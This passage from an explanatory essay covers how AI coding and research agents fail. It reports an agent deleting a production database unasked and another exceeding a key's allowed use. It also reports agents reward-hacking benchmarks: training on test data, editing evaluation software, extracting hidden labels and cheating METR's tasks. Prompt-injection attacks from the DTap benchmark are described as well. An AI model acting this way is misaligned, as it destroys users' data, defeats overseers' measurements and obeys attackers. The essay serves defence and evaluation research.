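Many of those who wrote about the incident blame the systems around the agent more than the agent itself. Crane criticises Cursor for marketing safety features that didn't work, but considers Railway's failures arguably worse because they affect every customer. He objects that Railway deleted a production volume without asking for confirmation, stored the backups in the same place as the data, and issued tokens with unlimited permissions. In *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, Madden (2026) argues that such losses are "tool failures" and not really failures of the agent. Madden writes for a company that sells database software, so he has an interest in this view, but there is a good argument for it. A tired programmer or a faulty script could have sent the same request with the same token, and Railway would still have deleted the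 volume.

Railway accepted much of the criticism. Within days, it extended the 48-hour recovery period to deletions made through the API, which suggests that this safeguard would not have been difficult to add earlier. It also delayed the deletion of backups.

Crane writes that every Railway token can do everything, but Abdelwahab replies that customers can restrict a token to one workspace or one project, and within a project to one environment. The PocketOS token covered the entire account, and he admits that the process for creating it didn't make the choice obvious. A token restricted to staging would have prevented this deletion. But PocketOS needed a token to manage web addresses, presumably including those of the live service. A token restricted to production might still have allowed the deletion, because none of these restrictions limits a token to one kind of operation. Only the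 permissions that Railway offers to outside applications appear to be more specific.

The following table compares the changes that each side proposes, along with the restrictions on the agent discussed above.

| Change | Likely effect on 24 April |
|---|---|
| The agent can use only fixed tools, none of which runs other code | The agent cannot send the request |
| The agent's commands can reach only approved addresses, not Railway's API | The request never arrives |
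| The computer holds no permanent Railway token | Railway rejects the request |
| The token works only for web addresses | Railway rejects the request |
| Railway asks a person to confirm | The person may notice that the volume belongs to production |
| Railway delays deletion by 48 hours | PocketOS cancels the deletion |
| PocketOS has recent backups with another company | PocketOS loses only the changes since the last backup |

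Railway's design explains why one request could do so much damage. Delayed deletion and separate backups also protect against human error and hardware faults, so they would be worth having even if PocketOS had never used an agent. They do less against other kinds of harm. For example, a 48-hour recovery period for volumes would not have helped if the agent had used a token for an email service to write to every rental customer.

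Railway's design also does not explain why an agent with a task in staging sent a deletion request that nobody had asked for. With a token that had narrower permissions, the agent could have made the same mistake and received an error message. It might then have stopped or looked for another token. Restricting what the agent can run and reach addresses this part of the problem for every service the company uses, not just Railway.

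Each explanation is therefore correct about a different part of the accident. If a company can make only one change quickly, removing powerful tokens from the computers where agents work is probably the best choice, because it prevents the deletion without making the agent less useful for writing code.

### The reported deletion of 48,000 files

In September 2026, a developer reported a deletion with a different cause. The only source is a Reddit post, since deleted, so the details are less certain than those of the PocketOS case, which the hosting company confirmed.

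In TechRadar's retelling, *'I broke something'*, the developer asked Claude Code to make 11 repairs to software for analysing historical stock-option prices. He told the agent to work on copies of the relevant files and leave the originals alone. Ten repairs went well. For the last, the agent had to delete an old test copy of the project and build a new one.

The old test copy contained 614 junctions, which are Windows links that look like ordinary folders but lead to folders elsewhere on the computer. These led to the developer's live files. The agent's clean-up reportedly followed them and removed about 55,550 files in 103 seconds, of which 7,332 belonged to the test copy and 48,218 were live files.

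The Czech site Volný, in *AI dostala přístup k počítači*, adds an important detail. The agent had reportedly written its own clean-up script in Python, and the script was supposed to avoid symbolic links, another kind of pointer from one folder to another. A simplified script with the same fault might look like this:

```python
def delete_files(folder):
    for item in folder.iterdir():
        if item.is_symlink():
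            continue
        if item.is_dir():
            delete_files(item)
        else:
            item.unlink()
```

The function goes through a folder, skipping symbolic links, repeating the process in each subfolder, and deleting each file (`unlink` in Python). A programmer who reads the code might well approve it, because it explicitly skips symbolic links. But Windows distinguishes junctions from symbolic links. For a junction, `is_symlink()` returns `False` and `is_dir()` returns `True`, so the function enters the live folder and deletes its files.

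The PocketOS agent sent a request that nobody had asked for, whereas this developer did want the old copy deleted. The script was based on the mistaken belief that avoiding symbolic links would keep it inside the test copy. It would have worked correctly on a folder without junctions, so testing it on an ordinary folder would not have revealed the error.

Speed also mattered more in this case. The script removed more than 500 files a second, so nobody could have noticed the problem and stopped it in time. An agent that had to delete files one by one with a fixed tool would have needed thousands of turns, and the model or the developer might have noticed unfamiliar file names. But few developers would put up with such a slow tool. They would probably provide one that deletes whole folders, and its author could overlook junctions too. As with the misread dates, though, the author would have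 to fix the error only once.

Git could still list 7,221 file names but could not restore their contents, because the clean-up had reportedly also deleted the folders in which Git stores the project's contents and history. Infobae's *Un agente de IA de Claude borra miles de archivos en segundos* (2026) points out that a local repository is not an independent backup, since one operation can destroy both the files and their history. Many commenters on Reddit blamed the developer for not keeping a copy on a remote service such as GitHub.

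A remote copy would have saved most of the work but not prevented the deletion. The script could have prevented it by finding the real location of each item and stopping if it lay outside the test copy, but that again depends on the model including the right check. An operating-system restriction that lets the agent's programs change files only in the test copy works even if the model's code doesn't account for junctions. Volný notes that Claude Code lets users control which folders it can access. Developers need to make sure that such a setting also applies to the scripts the agent runs, not only to its own tools for opening and editing files.

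Other users have reported similar accidents. In *Agent ran rmdir /s /q on Windows and deleted user profile data*, a post on Cursor's forum, a user describes asking the agent to delete one subfolder. The agent reportedly misplaced the quotation marks in the command, which then deleted much of the user's personal folder, including documents, downloads and the repository. The command doesn't use the Recycle Bin, so the user could not restore the files from there.

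### How often agents refuse risky operations

Individual accidents don't show how common such failures are. Researchers have instead tested how agents respond when somebody asks them to do something dangerous.

*RedCode* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2024) is one of the first large tests of this kind. It contains 4,050 requests based on 25 risky scenarios from 8 domains, such as operating systems, file systems, websites and program logic. Some requests contain Python code or Bash shell commands, and others describe the operation in ordinary language. The researchers tested 19 agents, each combining a language model with one of three agent designs, including CodeAct.

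Each agent worked in a container, and a script inspected the container afterwards to see what had actually happened. For instance, if the request was to delete the file that lists a Linux computer's user accounts, the script checked whether the file still existed. Each run counted as a refusal, a failed attempt or a completed risky operation.

Agents generally refused few requests and completed many of the risky operations, but the results varied by domain:

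| Domain | Refusals | Likely reason, according to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Operating system and file system | Higher than in most other domains | The requests named sensitive files or obviously dangerous operations |
| Websites | Fairly high for GPT-4, low for other agents | GPT-4 may have recognised words such as "malicious" in the addresses |
| Program logic and cybersecurity | Low | The dangers looked like ordinary bugs, such as a badly chosen starting value for random numbers |

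When Guo and colleagues replaced the suspicious website addresses with random characters, refusals fell further. The PocketOS request also identified the volume by a string of letters and digits. A model may recognise that it shouldn't delete a file of user accounts, but `3d2c42fb-...` doesn't show whether the volume holds test data or every booking from the past three months.

The agents were also less likely to refuse a request written in ordinary language, as most users' requests are, than the same request written in code. Safety instructions in the prompt had some effect, but the agents still completed many of the risky operations. OpenCodeInterpreter was the safest of the three agent designs, which the researchers attribute to restrictions its developers had written into the software itself.

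These models are now two years old, and stronger models in the test tended to refuse more often, so the rates are mainly of historical interest. A newer experiment suggests that refusals remain a poor measure of safety. In *Execution-Grounded Security Testing for Coding Agents in Software Engineering Pipelines*, Ge, Sun and colleagues (2026) ignored the agents' replies and examined commands, program records and changed files in an isolated container. They report that agents refused 44.4% of risky operations that came as code and 28.0% of those that came as text, but verified unsafe execution reached 73.6% for code and 53.9% for text.

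The two figures for code add up to more than 100%, presumably because the researchers could revise a request after an agent refused it. The researchers were trying to make the agents fail, so these percentages don't measure how often agents cause damage in ordinary work, but they show that an agent's refusal of a dangerous request is weak evidence that it will never carry out the same operation.

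In both experiments, somebody asked for the risky operation, and the agent could have refused. Neither reproduces what happened at PocketOS, where the agent chose to delete the volume while trying to complete a harmless task. A better test would give agents ordinary tasks with an obstacle, such as a password that doesn't work, and leave a powerful token in a nearby file. It would then count how often the agents use the token.

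These results also can't show whether planning in code makes agents more dangerous. All three designs in RedCode ran code, and none limited the model to fixed tools. Refusal rates differed when Guo and colleagues used versions of the same small model in all three, which shows that the surrounding software matters. Yang and colleagues compared code with the usual tools on the same agents, but they measured success and cost, not safety. A fair comparison would give one model the same tasks with code and with fixed tools, then count the changes nobody requested.

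### Editing code and operating a live system

An agent is much riskier when it operates a live system than when it edits a repository. A person can test the edits it proposes to a repository and reject them, but its commands on a live system take effect as they run, often on data that has no other up-to-date copy.

For example, suppose a rental company wants to split its column of customer names into first names and surnames. An agent can write a migration, a program that changes the structure of a database, and run it on a copy with invented customers. If the program drops every middle name, a test may catch the error, and the agent can correct the code and try again on a new copy. Planning in code works well for this task. Running the same migration on the production database is a different task, because Git can restore the previous version of the program but not the middle names it deleted.

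A task's name doesn't reliably show which kind it is. The PocketOS agent was working in staging, and the developer on Reddit reportedly had his agent working on a copy, but in both cases the code could reach live data. Some repositories automatically publish every accepted change, so approving an edit changes the live system within minutes. In others, the tests connect to the production database because somebody put its password in a settings file.

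Before they start, developers can check the separation by logging in with the agent's account, searching the files it can read for tokens and passwords, and trying a harmless request to production, such as listing the volumes. If Railway returns the list, the agent probably has more than read access. Developers can also check that the repository has an up-to-date remote copy that the agent's account cannot delete or overwrite.

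Some work on live systems still suits an agent. When a website stops working, an agent with read-only access can search thousands of log entries, find the first error and suggest a command to fix it. A programmer can then check which environment the command affects before running it. Railway's staged changes feature similarly collects the changes to a project and shows them to the user before any take effect.

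For routine changes, such as restarting a service, a fixed tool that works only on that service is usually better than a general command line. Deleting production data is rare enough that a person can do it by hand, or at least approve it first. This takes a few minutes and gives up some of the convenience that makes agents attractive. Crane told Leib that he still intends to use AI every day, but that he had thought his company was protected.

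## Model training: when the agent can change what it is measured by

PocketOS's customers noticed the deletion within a day because their bookings were missing. Failures in model training are harder to notice, because an agent that can write code can often raise a model's score without improving the model.

Training a model means adjusting its weights, the numbers inside it, until its outputs fit a set of examples. An agent that does this in code collects and cleans the examples, then writes and runs a training script. It tests the trained model, reads the score, and changes the data or the script before the next run. Fixed tools can handle part of this work, such as trying different settings, but they can't cover every way of selecting or rewording examples.

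In an early case from the CodeAct study by Wang and colleagues, a small agent based on the open model Mistral-7B downloaded a table, split its rows into training and test data, and trained a regression model to predict the numbers in one column from the other columns. The agent used scikit-learn, a popular Python library for machine learning, and corrected its own errors. Agents have since been used to train language models, where a single run can take hours.

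### Ten hours with one GPU

A language model first learns to continue text. The resulting base model often answers questions in the wrong format or ignores instructions. Developers then post-train it, which means training it further on examples of good answers or rewarding it for correct ones. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents can do post-training on their own.

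Each agent received one of four small base models, one of seven benchmarks, internet access and an Nvidia H100 GPU (a chip suited to training models). It had ten hours to raise the model's score and got no training data or starter code. It could run the scoring script as often as it liked, but the rules prohibited training on the test questions, editing the script, and submitting anything other than a trained version of the base model.

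In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 had to improve Google's Gemma-3-4B on HumanEval, a benchmark of short Python functions. The base model solved none of the first 20 problems. The agent looked for programming exercises online, wrote a filter to remove any that matched the test, and started training on 203,178 examples. Training hit a time limit after 5 hours and 43 minutes, when it was 38% complete. With just under four hours left, the agent cut the data to 20,000 examples and trained a model that solved 28.7% of the problems. A final training run with 30,000 examples raised this to 37.3%. The agent also supplied a missing configuration file. The charges for Claude itself came to $4.62.

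The best agent, which used Claude Opus 4.6, reached a weighted average of 23.2% across all the benchmarks, compared with 7.5% for the base models and 51.1% for the versions that their developers had post-trained. The base models reached 18.1% without any further training when their prompts included a few worked examples, which makes the agent's gain over 7.5% less impressive. Rank and colleagues expect that an agent can reach about 30% mainly by teaching a model to follow instructions and use the right answer format.

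Agents did best on narrow targets. On an earlier version of BFCL, the tool-use benchmark that Patel and colleagues used, GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Gemma-3-4B to a score of 89%, whereas Google's post-trained version scored 67%. Google's version also has to handle many other tasks, so this doesn't show that the agent could replace Google's engineers. These scores date from March 2026. *TrainExplorer* (2026) has since run newer agents on the same benchmark, including ones that use Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

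### How leaked test data inflates a score

A test score estimates how well a model will do on material it hasn't seen. Suppose a company trains a small model on last year's emails to recognise refund requests, then tests it on 200 emails that employees have labelled. The model labels 160 correctly, or 80%.

Now suppose the agent adds 100 of the test emails, with their labels, to the training data, and the model memorises them. It gets all of those 100 right and, as before, 80 of the other 100, so its score rises to 90% even though it is no better at handling new emails. In general, if a fraction *m* of the test leaks in this way and the model's true accuracy is *a*, the score becomes *m* + (1 − *m*) × *a*, which here is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9.

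| What the agent does | Score on the test | Accuracy on new emails |
|---|---|---|
| Trains on last year's emails | 80% | 80% |
| Corrects mislabelled emails in the training data first | 85% | 85% |
| Adds half the test to last year's emails | 90% | 80% |
| Trains on last year's emails 20 times and submits the best model | About 85% | 80% |

The company would choose the third model and reject the second, which is the only real improvement.

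The problem in the fourth row can occur without leaked data. Training involves random choices, such as the order of the examples, so the same script produces a slightly different model each time. With 200 test emails and a true accuracy of 80%, chance typically moves the score by about 2.8 percentage points in either direction. If the scores vary independently, the best of 20 scores will average about 85%, even though all the models are equally good.

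Raising a measured score by a route that defeats the purpose of the measure is called reward hacking. An agent can do it by mistake. The BFCL questions, for instance, are available on Hugging Face in a subset called "train", so an agent might write something like this:

```python
examples = load_dataset("bfcl", split="train")
```

The "train" subset that this line loads contains the test itself. Programmers normally load training data with a line like this, and a reviewer would probably see nothing wrong with it. GPT-5.1 Codex Max often failed to detect the problem, and in its 12 runs on BFCL it used the test data with three of the four base models. This is a silent error, like the misread dates in the coffee file.

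Rank and colleagues gave any run that broke the rules the score of the untrained base model, so the 89% on BFCL presumably came from a run that passed their check. However, they used another language model to check the runs, and they acknowledge that it can make mistakes. The agent's most impressive result was also on the benchmark where it had repeatedly trained on the test.

### Shortcuts in PostTrainBench

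Other violations are harder to explain as mistakes. When Rank and colleagues extended the test to more agents, the inspector flagged 23 cases of contamination by five of them. MiniMax M2.5 copied all 448 questions of GPQA, a science benchmark, into the training data ten times. It wrote in a code comment that the purpose was to "overfit to GPQA", meaning to memorise the test. Claude Opus 4.6 copied test problems into a script that supposedly generated new exercises, and in one case changed only the function names.

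Some agents used the test less directly. Opus 4.6 looked up which BFCL questions its model had got wrong and wrote training examples for those exact failures. Kimi K2.5 read the grading criteria for a medical benchmark and tailored its training data to them. The boundary between preparation and cheating isn't always clear, but the score on the medical benchmark no longer measures how well the model gives medical advice in general.

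Agents also found ways to raise the score without training on the test. After several failed attempts, Kimi K2.5 submitted the developer's post-trained model as its own work. In an earlier version of the experiment with simpler instructions, an agent running in Codex edited the evaluation software to increase its scores.

One violation resembles the PocketOS case. Some benchmarks needed an OpenAI model to grade the answers, so the agent's environment contained an access key for OpenAI's service. The instructions allowed the agent to use the key only for grading. About two and a half hours into its run, GPT-5.1 Codex Max noted that it was not allowed to use the service to generate training data. Around the seventh hour, after several models had produced garbled text, it used the service for that purpose anyway. Rank and colleagues think the rule had probably dropped out of the context window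 by then. A key that worked only from the scoring script would have prevented this.

Opus 4.6 scored highest and was also flagged most often, with 12 flags in 84 runs. Rank and colleagues suggest that more capable agents are better at finding shortcuts. The evidence for this is mixed, because Gemini 3.1 Pro came second with 21.6%, less than two points behind, and had no flags.

Much of the problem comes from planning in code. If the agent had only a fixed tool that trained on approved datasets and another that returned a score, it could not load the test, edit the evaluation software or use a stray key, though it could still train the same model 20 times and submit the best one. But such tools would also have stopped Opus 4.5 from writing its own filter or repairing the missing configuration file. AutoTrainess, one of the systems in the *TrainExplorer* comparison, falls between these designs.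 It gives the agent structured interfaces that incorporate human expertise in training models.

### METR's three figures for GPT-5.6 Sol

Reward hacking also affects attempts to measure the agents. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tried to estimate the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. It doesn't measure how long the model can keep running (eWeek, *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, 2026).

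METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same harness. METR defines cheating as any attempt to exploit a bug in the test environment or use a prohibited strategy instead of solving the task. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

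The estimate depends heavily on how METR treats these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Suppose, as a simplified example, that a model attempts ten tasks that would each take a person 40 hours. It solves two honestly, cheats on five and fails three. Its success rate is 20% if cheating counts as failure and 70% if it counts as success, so its time horizon is below 40 hours in the first case and above it in the second. Leaving out the cheating attempts gives a rate of 40%, but from only five tasks. When METR left out cheating attempts, it lost all the data for several of its most informative long tasks. The top of the resulting interval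 was 11,400 hours, which is more than five years of full-time work.

METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. The lowest isn't a safe minimum for what the model can do either, since a model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that 11.3 hours would put the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, while 270 hours is nearly seven working weeks. METR concluded from other benchmark results and the long-term trend that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, but METR says this did not change its conclusions.

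METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so openly, because this suggests OpenAI would also detect more serious misbehaviour. If later models appear to cheat much less, they may have improved or learned to avoid detection. METR thinks outsiders can't tell which from tests before release and would need much deeper access to a company's internal systems.

### Putting the scorer out of reach

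The obvious defence is to keep the test and the scoring script on a separate machine. The agent sends its trained model there and gets back a score. *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (Abdelnabi, Hicks and colleagues, 2026) recommends this separation for benchmarks that test agents' hacking skills. It argues that most such benchmarks rely on the agent to attempt the intended task, which makes little sense when the test rewards finding weaknesses in computer systems.

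They also suggest two other methods, though neither offers a guarantee. The first is to plant canaries, which are hidden random values that an honest agent has no reason to read. The refund company could put a meaningless code word in the file of test labels. If that word later turned up in the agent's training data, the company would know that the agent had opened the file. The second is to pay for a deliberate attack. If an agent told to cheat can't break the benchmark for, say, $10,000, other agents are less likely to break it during an ordinary run.

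Wen, Qiu and colleagues found in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that separation doesn't stop every form of reward hacking. In a project that Anthropic announced in April 2026, they asked nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 to find better ways of training a strong model with labels from a weaker one. They scored each method by how much it closed the performance gap between the weak model and the strong model trained on correct labels. If the weak model gets 60% of answers right and the strong model would get 80% with correct labels, a method that brings the strong model to 75% scores 0.75. Two of the researchers scored 0.23 after seven days of tuning existing methods, while the agents reached 0.97 in five days.

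Wen and colleagues had removed the correct labels from the agents' sandboxes, so the agents had to send their predictions to a remote server, which returned only a score. The agents still extracted some of the labels. In the refund example, an agent could submit all 200 predictions, change its answer for one email and submit them again. If the score rises by half a point, the new answer is correct, and if it falls, the old one was. Wen and colleagues' agents did this for the five examples they were least sure of. They also trained models with many random seeds and kept the best, as in the last row of the table of refund models.

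Limiting submissions helped only when the agents were allowed about 10 over hundreds of hours of work. Under looser, more practical limits, they used their submissions more carefully. The researchers had not predicted any of these tricks, and they advise testing the agents' methods on new datasets. The best method passed this test on both mathematics and programming problems, while a second worked only on mathematics. When the researchers tried one of the agents' top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, it improved the result by 0.5 points, which could have been due to chance.

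Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, built a stricter system. Their agents, running Claude Opus 4.8, tried to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small models, such as deception, agreeing with a user's false beliefs, and following instructions hidden in a document. Each method could use one GPU for about 30 minutes. The agents submitted a trained model to a separate evaluator and never saw the test questions, so they couldn't extract labels by changing single answers, as Wen and colleagues' agents had done.

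The scoring formula also gave no credit for improving only some of the benchmarks. For each benchmark, the evaluator calculated what fraction of the gap between the original score and a perfect score the new model had closed. It then took the geometric mean of these fractions, which for three benchmarks is the cube root of their product. A method that closes 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and nothing on the third has an ordinary average of 53% but a geometric mean of zero. The evaluator also rejected models that had become clearly worse at general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions. The operating system kept a further benchmark hidden from the agents throughout.

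On that hidden benchmark, the agents' top-scoring method beat the original model for all ten behaviours. The improvements also carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger, and to nearly all the tests with Petri, a tool that simulates long conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. But the problems did not disappear. For agreement with false beliefs, two runs of the full system closed 23.3% and 29.4% of the gap. For deception, Anthropic reports 85%, compared with 20% for human researchers. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the researchers each submitted an idea without being able to test and revise it, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts.

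A monitor, also running Opus 4.8, found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 methods. In 26 cases the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score. In others it had imitated the format of a benchmark or tried to mislead the program that checked its code before training. Only one of the 39 reached the top three for its behaviour, and none became a reported result. The monitor may have missed some cases, and Chen and colleagues warn that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection. Still, the experiment shows that agents can develop useful training methods even when a monitor must approve their code and a separate evaluator withholds the test questions.

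### Compute costs and late results

Agents that train models can also waste a lot of money before anyone notices. For example, this code tries five learning rates (how far each step of training changes the weights), four batch sizes (how many examples go into a step) and three random seeds:

```python
for rate in [1e-5, 2e-5, 5e-5, 1e-4, 2e-4]:
    for batch in [8, 16, 32, 64]:
        for seed in [1, 2, 3]:
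            launch_run(rate, batch, seed)
```

These four lines start 60 runs. If each run uses an H100 for ten hours at $3 an hour, the top of the price range that Rank and colleagues give, the total cost is $1,800. If the training data contain an error, all 60 models are useless, and the agent may not find out until the last run ends, as with the loop of warning emails.

The experiments described here avoided large overruns because the researchers set fixed budgets. Wen and colleagues spent about $18,000 on 800 hours of agent work. A developer should set the spending limit in the cloud account, where the agent's code can't change it, and not just mention it in the prompt.

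A budget limits how much a failed run can waste, but it doesn't make bad results appear any sooner. The failed HumanEval run used more than half of the agent's ten hours. At that speed, training on the full dataset would have taken about 15 hours, and a trial of a few minutes could have shown this. A harness could require such a trial before any long run, along with a check that the first few outputs are readable.

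Other problems appear only after training. A model trained to pass one benchmark may have become worse at something nobody tested. Chen and colleagues admit that their methods may have damaged abilities that their three general tests didn't cover. The refund company would be wise to keep running the old model alongside the new one for a while and compare their answers to incoming emails.

### Research questions without a score

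All of these defences require a goal that somebody can turn into a score. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents two questions for which no such score existed. Both came from papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet published. One was how to control the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when a model for tabular data receives data unlike its training data.

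The agents ran Claude Opus 4.8, the same model that Chen and colleagues used. Each had six days, $3,000 for calls to the model, and further credit for GPUs. They did all the engineering themselves, except that the researchers had to fix a bug in the harness. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashed GPU servers, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers. Among the researchers' colleagues, 9 of the 11 who answered a question about this had predicted that the agents would get stuck on technical errors.

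The researchers behind the original papers then graded the results and rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had started with sensible ideas, similar to the researchers' own, but abandoned the most ambitious ones after small, weak experiments. The agent working on personas planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal would.

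The agents got feedback on their drafts from AI reviewers. Their own reviewing program never recommended acceptance and identified many of the faults that the human experts later raised, but the agents responded by adding caveats instead of redesigning the experiments. Both agents also gave too much weight to the most lenient of the outside reviewing tools. They spent less than half of their budget for model calls, so a larger one would probably not have helped.

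Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking. The agents gave up attractive claims when the evidence went against them, and supplied code to reproduce their results. However, they showed poor judgement about which experiments were worth doing, and their honest reporting didn't make up for it.

Two papers are a small sample. The graders also knew that an agent had written the work, and they may have preferred their own approach. Repeating one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's Codex software produced similar failures, so the results don't depend on a single model or harness. Planning in code didn't cause the failures, because fixed tools would have made the engineering harder without helping the agents recognise a weak experiment.

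It's less clear how much human guidance would help. Wen and colleagues' agents made faster progress when each started with a different research direction. Chen and colleagues saw no benefit from giving agents ideas written by experienced researchers, but people had already chosen the benchmarks in that experiment, so the agents didn't have to decide what counted as progress. For a question like the one about personas, a researcher would have to make that decision repeatedly as results came in. A better arrangement is for the agent to write the code and run the experiments while the researcher decides whether each result justifies dropping an idea.

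## Assistants that read email and web pages

An assistant that reads email and web pages takes in text from strangers, some of whom may want to control what it does. In contrast, nobody was trying to mislead the agents that deleted PocketOS's database or trained models on test questions.

Suppose an employee, Maya, tells her assistant to send her colleague Priya the document named in Monday's meeting notes. The notes are on a shared page that a guest from another company can edit. In the notes, the guest has written that any AI assistant reading the page should email the price list of Maya's company to the guest's address.

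The model receives Maya's request and the notes as one long text, and it may treat both as instructions. Prompt injection is text in the material an agent reads that the model treats as an instruction, even though it doesn't come from the user. An attacker can hide this text in a small white font, so Maya may never notice it.

Developers can train a model to ignore injected instructions or filter them out before the model reads them. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, point out that these defences make attacks harder but do not guarantee protection. Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, cites work by Nasr and colleagues in which attackers got past twelve recent defences by adapting to them.

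### How code widens the damage

Even if Maya's assistant has only three fixed tools, for reading notes, finding files and sending email, a misled model can send the price list to the guest. But the developer can see this risk from the list of tools and stop the attack by restricting the email tool to addresses inside the company.

That restriction does little if the assistant can run any code. A misled model can write a program that uploads the price list to a website, or one that goes through every file the process can open. The injected sentence needn't contain code, because the model writes the code itself. *CIBER* (2026), a security benchmark for agents that run code, describes this as a step from harmful text to remote code execution, in which an outsider gets a computer to run commands they choose.

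Allowing only a few commands is not enough either. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues discuss an assistant that can only search for and move files. An injected instruction could still make it search for confidential files and move them to a public network drive.

Text from outside can also cause harm without misleading the model. Anthropic's documentation on programmatic tool calling warns that the results a program receives can contain any text, including code, and tells developers to validate results from external sources because of the risk of code injection. The danger depends on how the program handles the text. Both of these lines turn a tool's result into a Python object:

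```python
record = eval(result)
record = json.loads(result)
```

The first line runs the result as Python code, so whoever wrote the text can get their own code run, while the second only reads it as data. As with date formats, an agent that plans in code makes this choice again in every program it writes, so whoever designs the sandbox has to assume that the agent will sometimes choose badly.

On the other hand, if the program prints only the document's title, the guest's sentence never enters the context window, so the model can't obey it. This protection is accidental, since the model's next program might print the whole page so that the model can find out why a search failed.

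### DTap's results in different kinds of work

*DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent test of such attacks. It simulates more than 50 services across 14 domains, including copies of Gmail, Slack, PayPal and Salesforce. In 1,998 of its tasks, an honest user makes an ordinary request while somebody else tries to take control of the agent. A program then inspects the simulated service to see whether the attacker succeeded, for example whether money has left an account.

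A separate AI agent developed the attacks, with up to ten rounds of improvement each, against an assistant that ran GPT-5.1. The researchers kept attacks that had worked and tried them on other agents. The table gives the share that succeeded in nine of the domains, for four of the eight combinations of model and harness:

| Domain | Google ADK, Gemini 3 Pro | OpenAI Agents SDK, GPT-5.4 | Claude Code, Sonnet 4.5 | OpenClaw, GPT-5.5 |
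|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 77.9% | 62.2% | 56.0% | 7.9% |
| Customer records | 69.9% | 53.8% | 40.6% | 32.4% |
| Office work | 65.9% | 50.8% | 35.8% | 42.4% |
| Web browsing | 62.2% | 42.9% | 4.5% | 17.5% |
| Finance | 60.0% | 35.9% | 7.1% | 15.5% |
| Legal work | 56.3% | 58.1% | 26.6% | 40.7% |
| Medical services | 49.1% | 37.5% | 51.7% | 19.1% |
| Research | 16.2% | 14.2% | 0.0% | 4.4% |
| Windows | 13.9% | 10.6% | 7.7% | 2.1% |
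| All 14 domains | 55.7% | 40.0% | 25.2% | 17.7% |

Attacks often succeeded in office work and customer records, where agents handle messages from many people and can send data out. In one test, the attacker planted a forged email thread that seemed to show the user approving the release of confidential customer data. The agent inferred consent from the thread and sent the data. Another attack split a theft into three harmless-looking requests: one to change an emergency contact, one to pay a deposit to that contact, and one to work through the to-do list that contained the other two.

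Chen and colleagues conclude that agents are more careful with payments and travel bookings. The results for Claude Code and OpenClaw with GPT-5.5 fit that conclusion, but 60.0% of attacks on Google's agent succeeded in finance and 84.2% in travel. These rates don't measure how much victims lose, so a low rate in finance could still mean larger losses than a high rate in office work.

These figures overstate the danger from a stranger who can only send an email. The researchers had selected attacks that worked on a similar agent, and many of the attacks altered the descriptions of the agent's tools or the instruction files it loads, which a stranger usually can't do. When the attack was only in material such as emails and web pages, 26.7% succeeded against Google's agent, 22.2% against the agent with GPT-5.4 and 19.7% against Claude Code. When the attack altered tool descriptions, the rates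 were 63.4%, 41.7% and 31.4%.

In DTap, agents built with Google's and OpenAI's harnesses often carried out a harmful action and refused it afterwards. DTap suggests that this happens because these harnesses run tool calls in batches, which gives the model little chance to consider the consequences of each call. Claude Code and OpenClaw make calls one after another. With the same model, GPT-5.2, attacks succeeded 46.7% of the time in OpenAI's harness and 35.6% in OpenClaw, although the harnesses also differ in other ways. A program with a loop can batch even more calls, so the problem could be worse for agents that plan in code, but DTap doesn't compare them with agents that use fixed tools.

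### Writing the program before reading the notes

Code has so far made prompt injection more dangerous, but planning in code can be the safer design if the model writes the whole program before it reads any third-party text.

The general idea is called plan-then-execute. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) divides the agent into a planner, which turns the user's request into a list of steps, and an executor, which carries them out. A conventional agent decides what to do next after reading each result, so any result can change what it does. With plan-then-execute, the planner finishes before the first result arrives, so an injected sentence can't add a step. The guide also recommends giving the executor only the tool it needs for the current step, so that it can't send email while it is reading notes.

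A fixed list of steps can still leave the details of each step open to manipulation. Suppose the plan is to read the notes and then send an email, and a model fills in the details of the email after reading the notes. A guest who has put instructions in the notes can't add a third step but may be able to change the recipient. A program can prevent this because it specifies where each detail comes from.

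Beurer-Kellner and colleagues call this version code-then-execute and give CaMeL as an existing example. Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues introduced CaMeL in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). In CaMeL, one model writes a program from the user's request alone. When the program needs something from untrusted text, a second model, which has no tools, reads that text. An interpreter runs the program line by line, tracks where each value came from, and checks it against rules before an action takes place.

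For Maya's request, a simplified program might look like this:

```python
notes = read_notes("Monday meeting")
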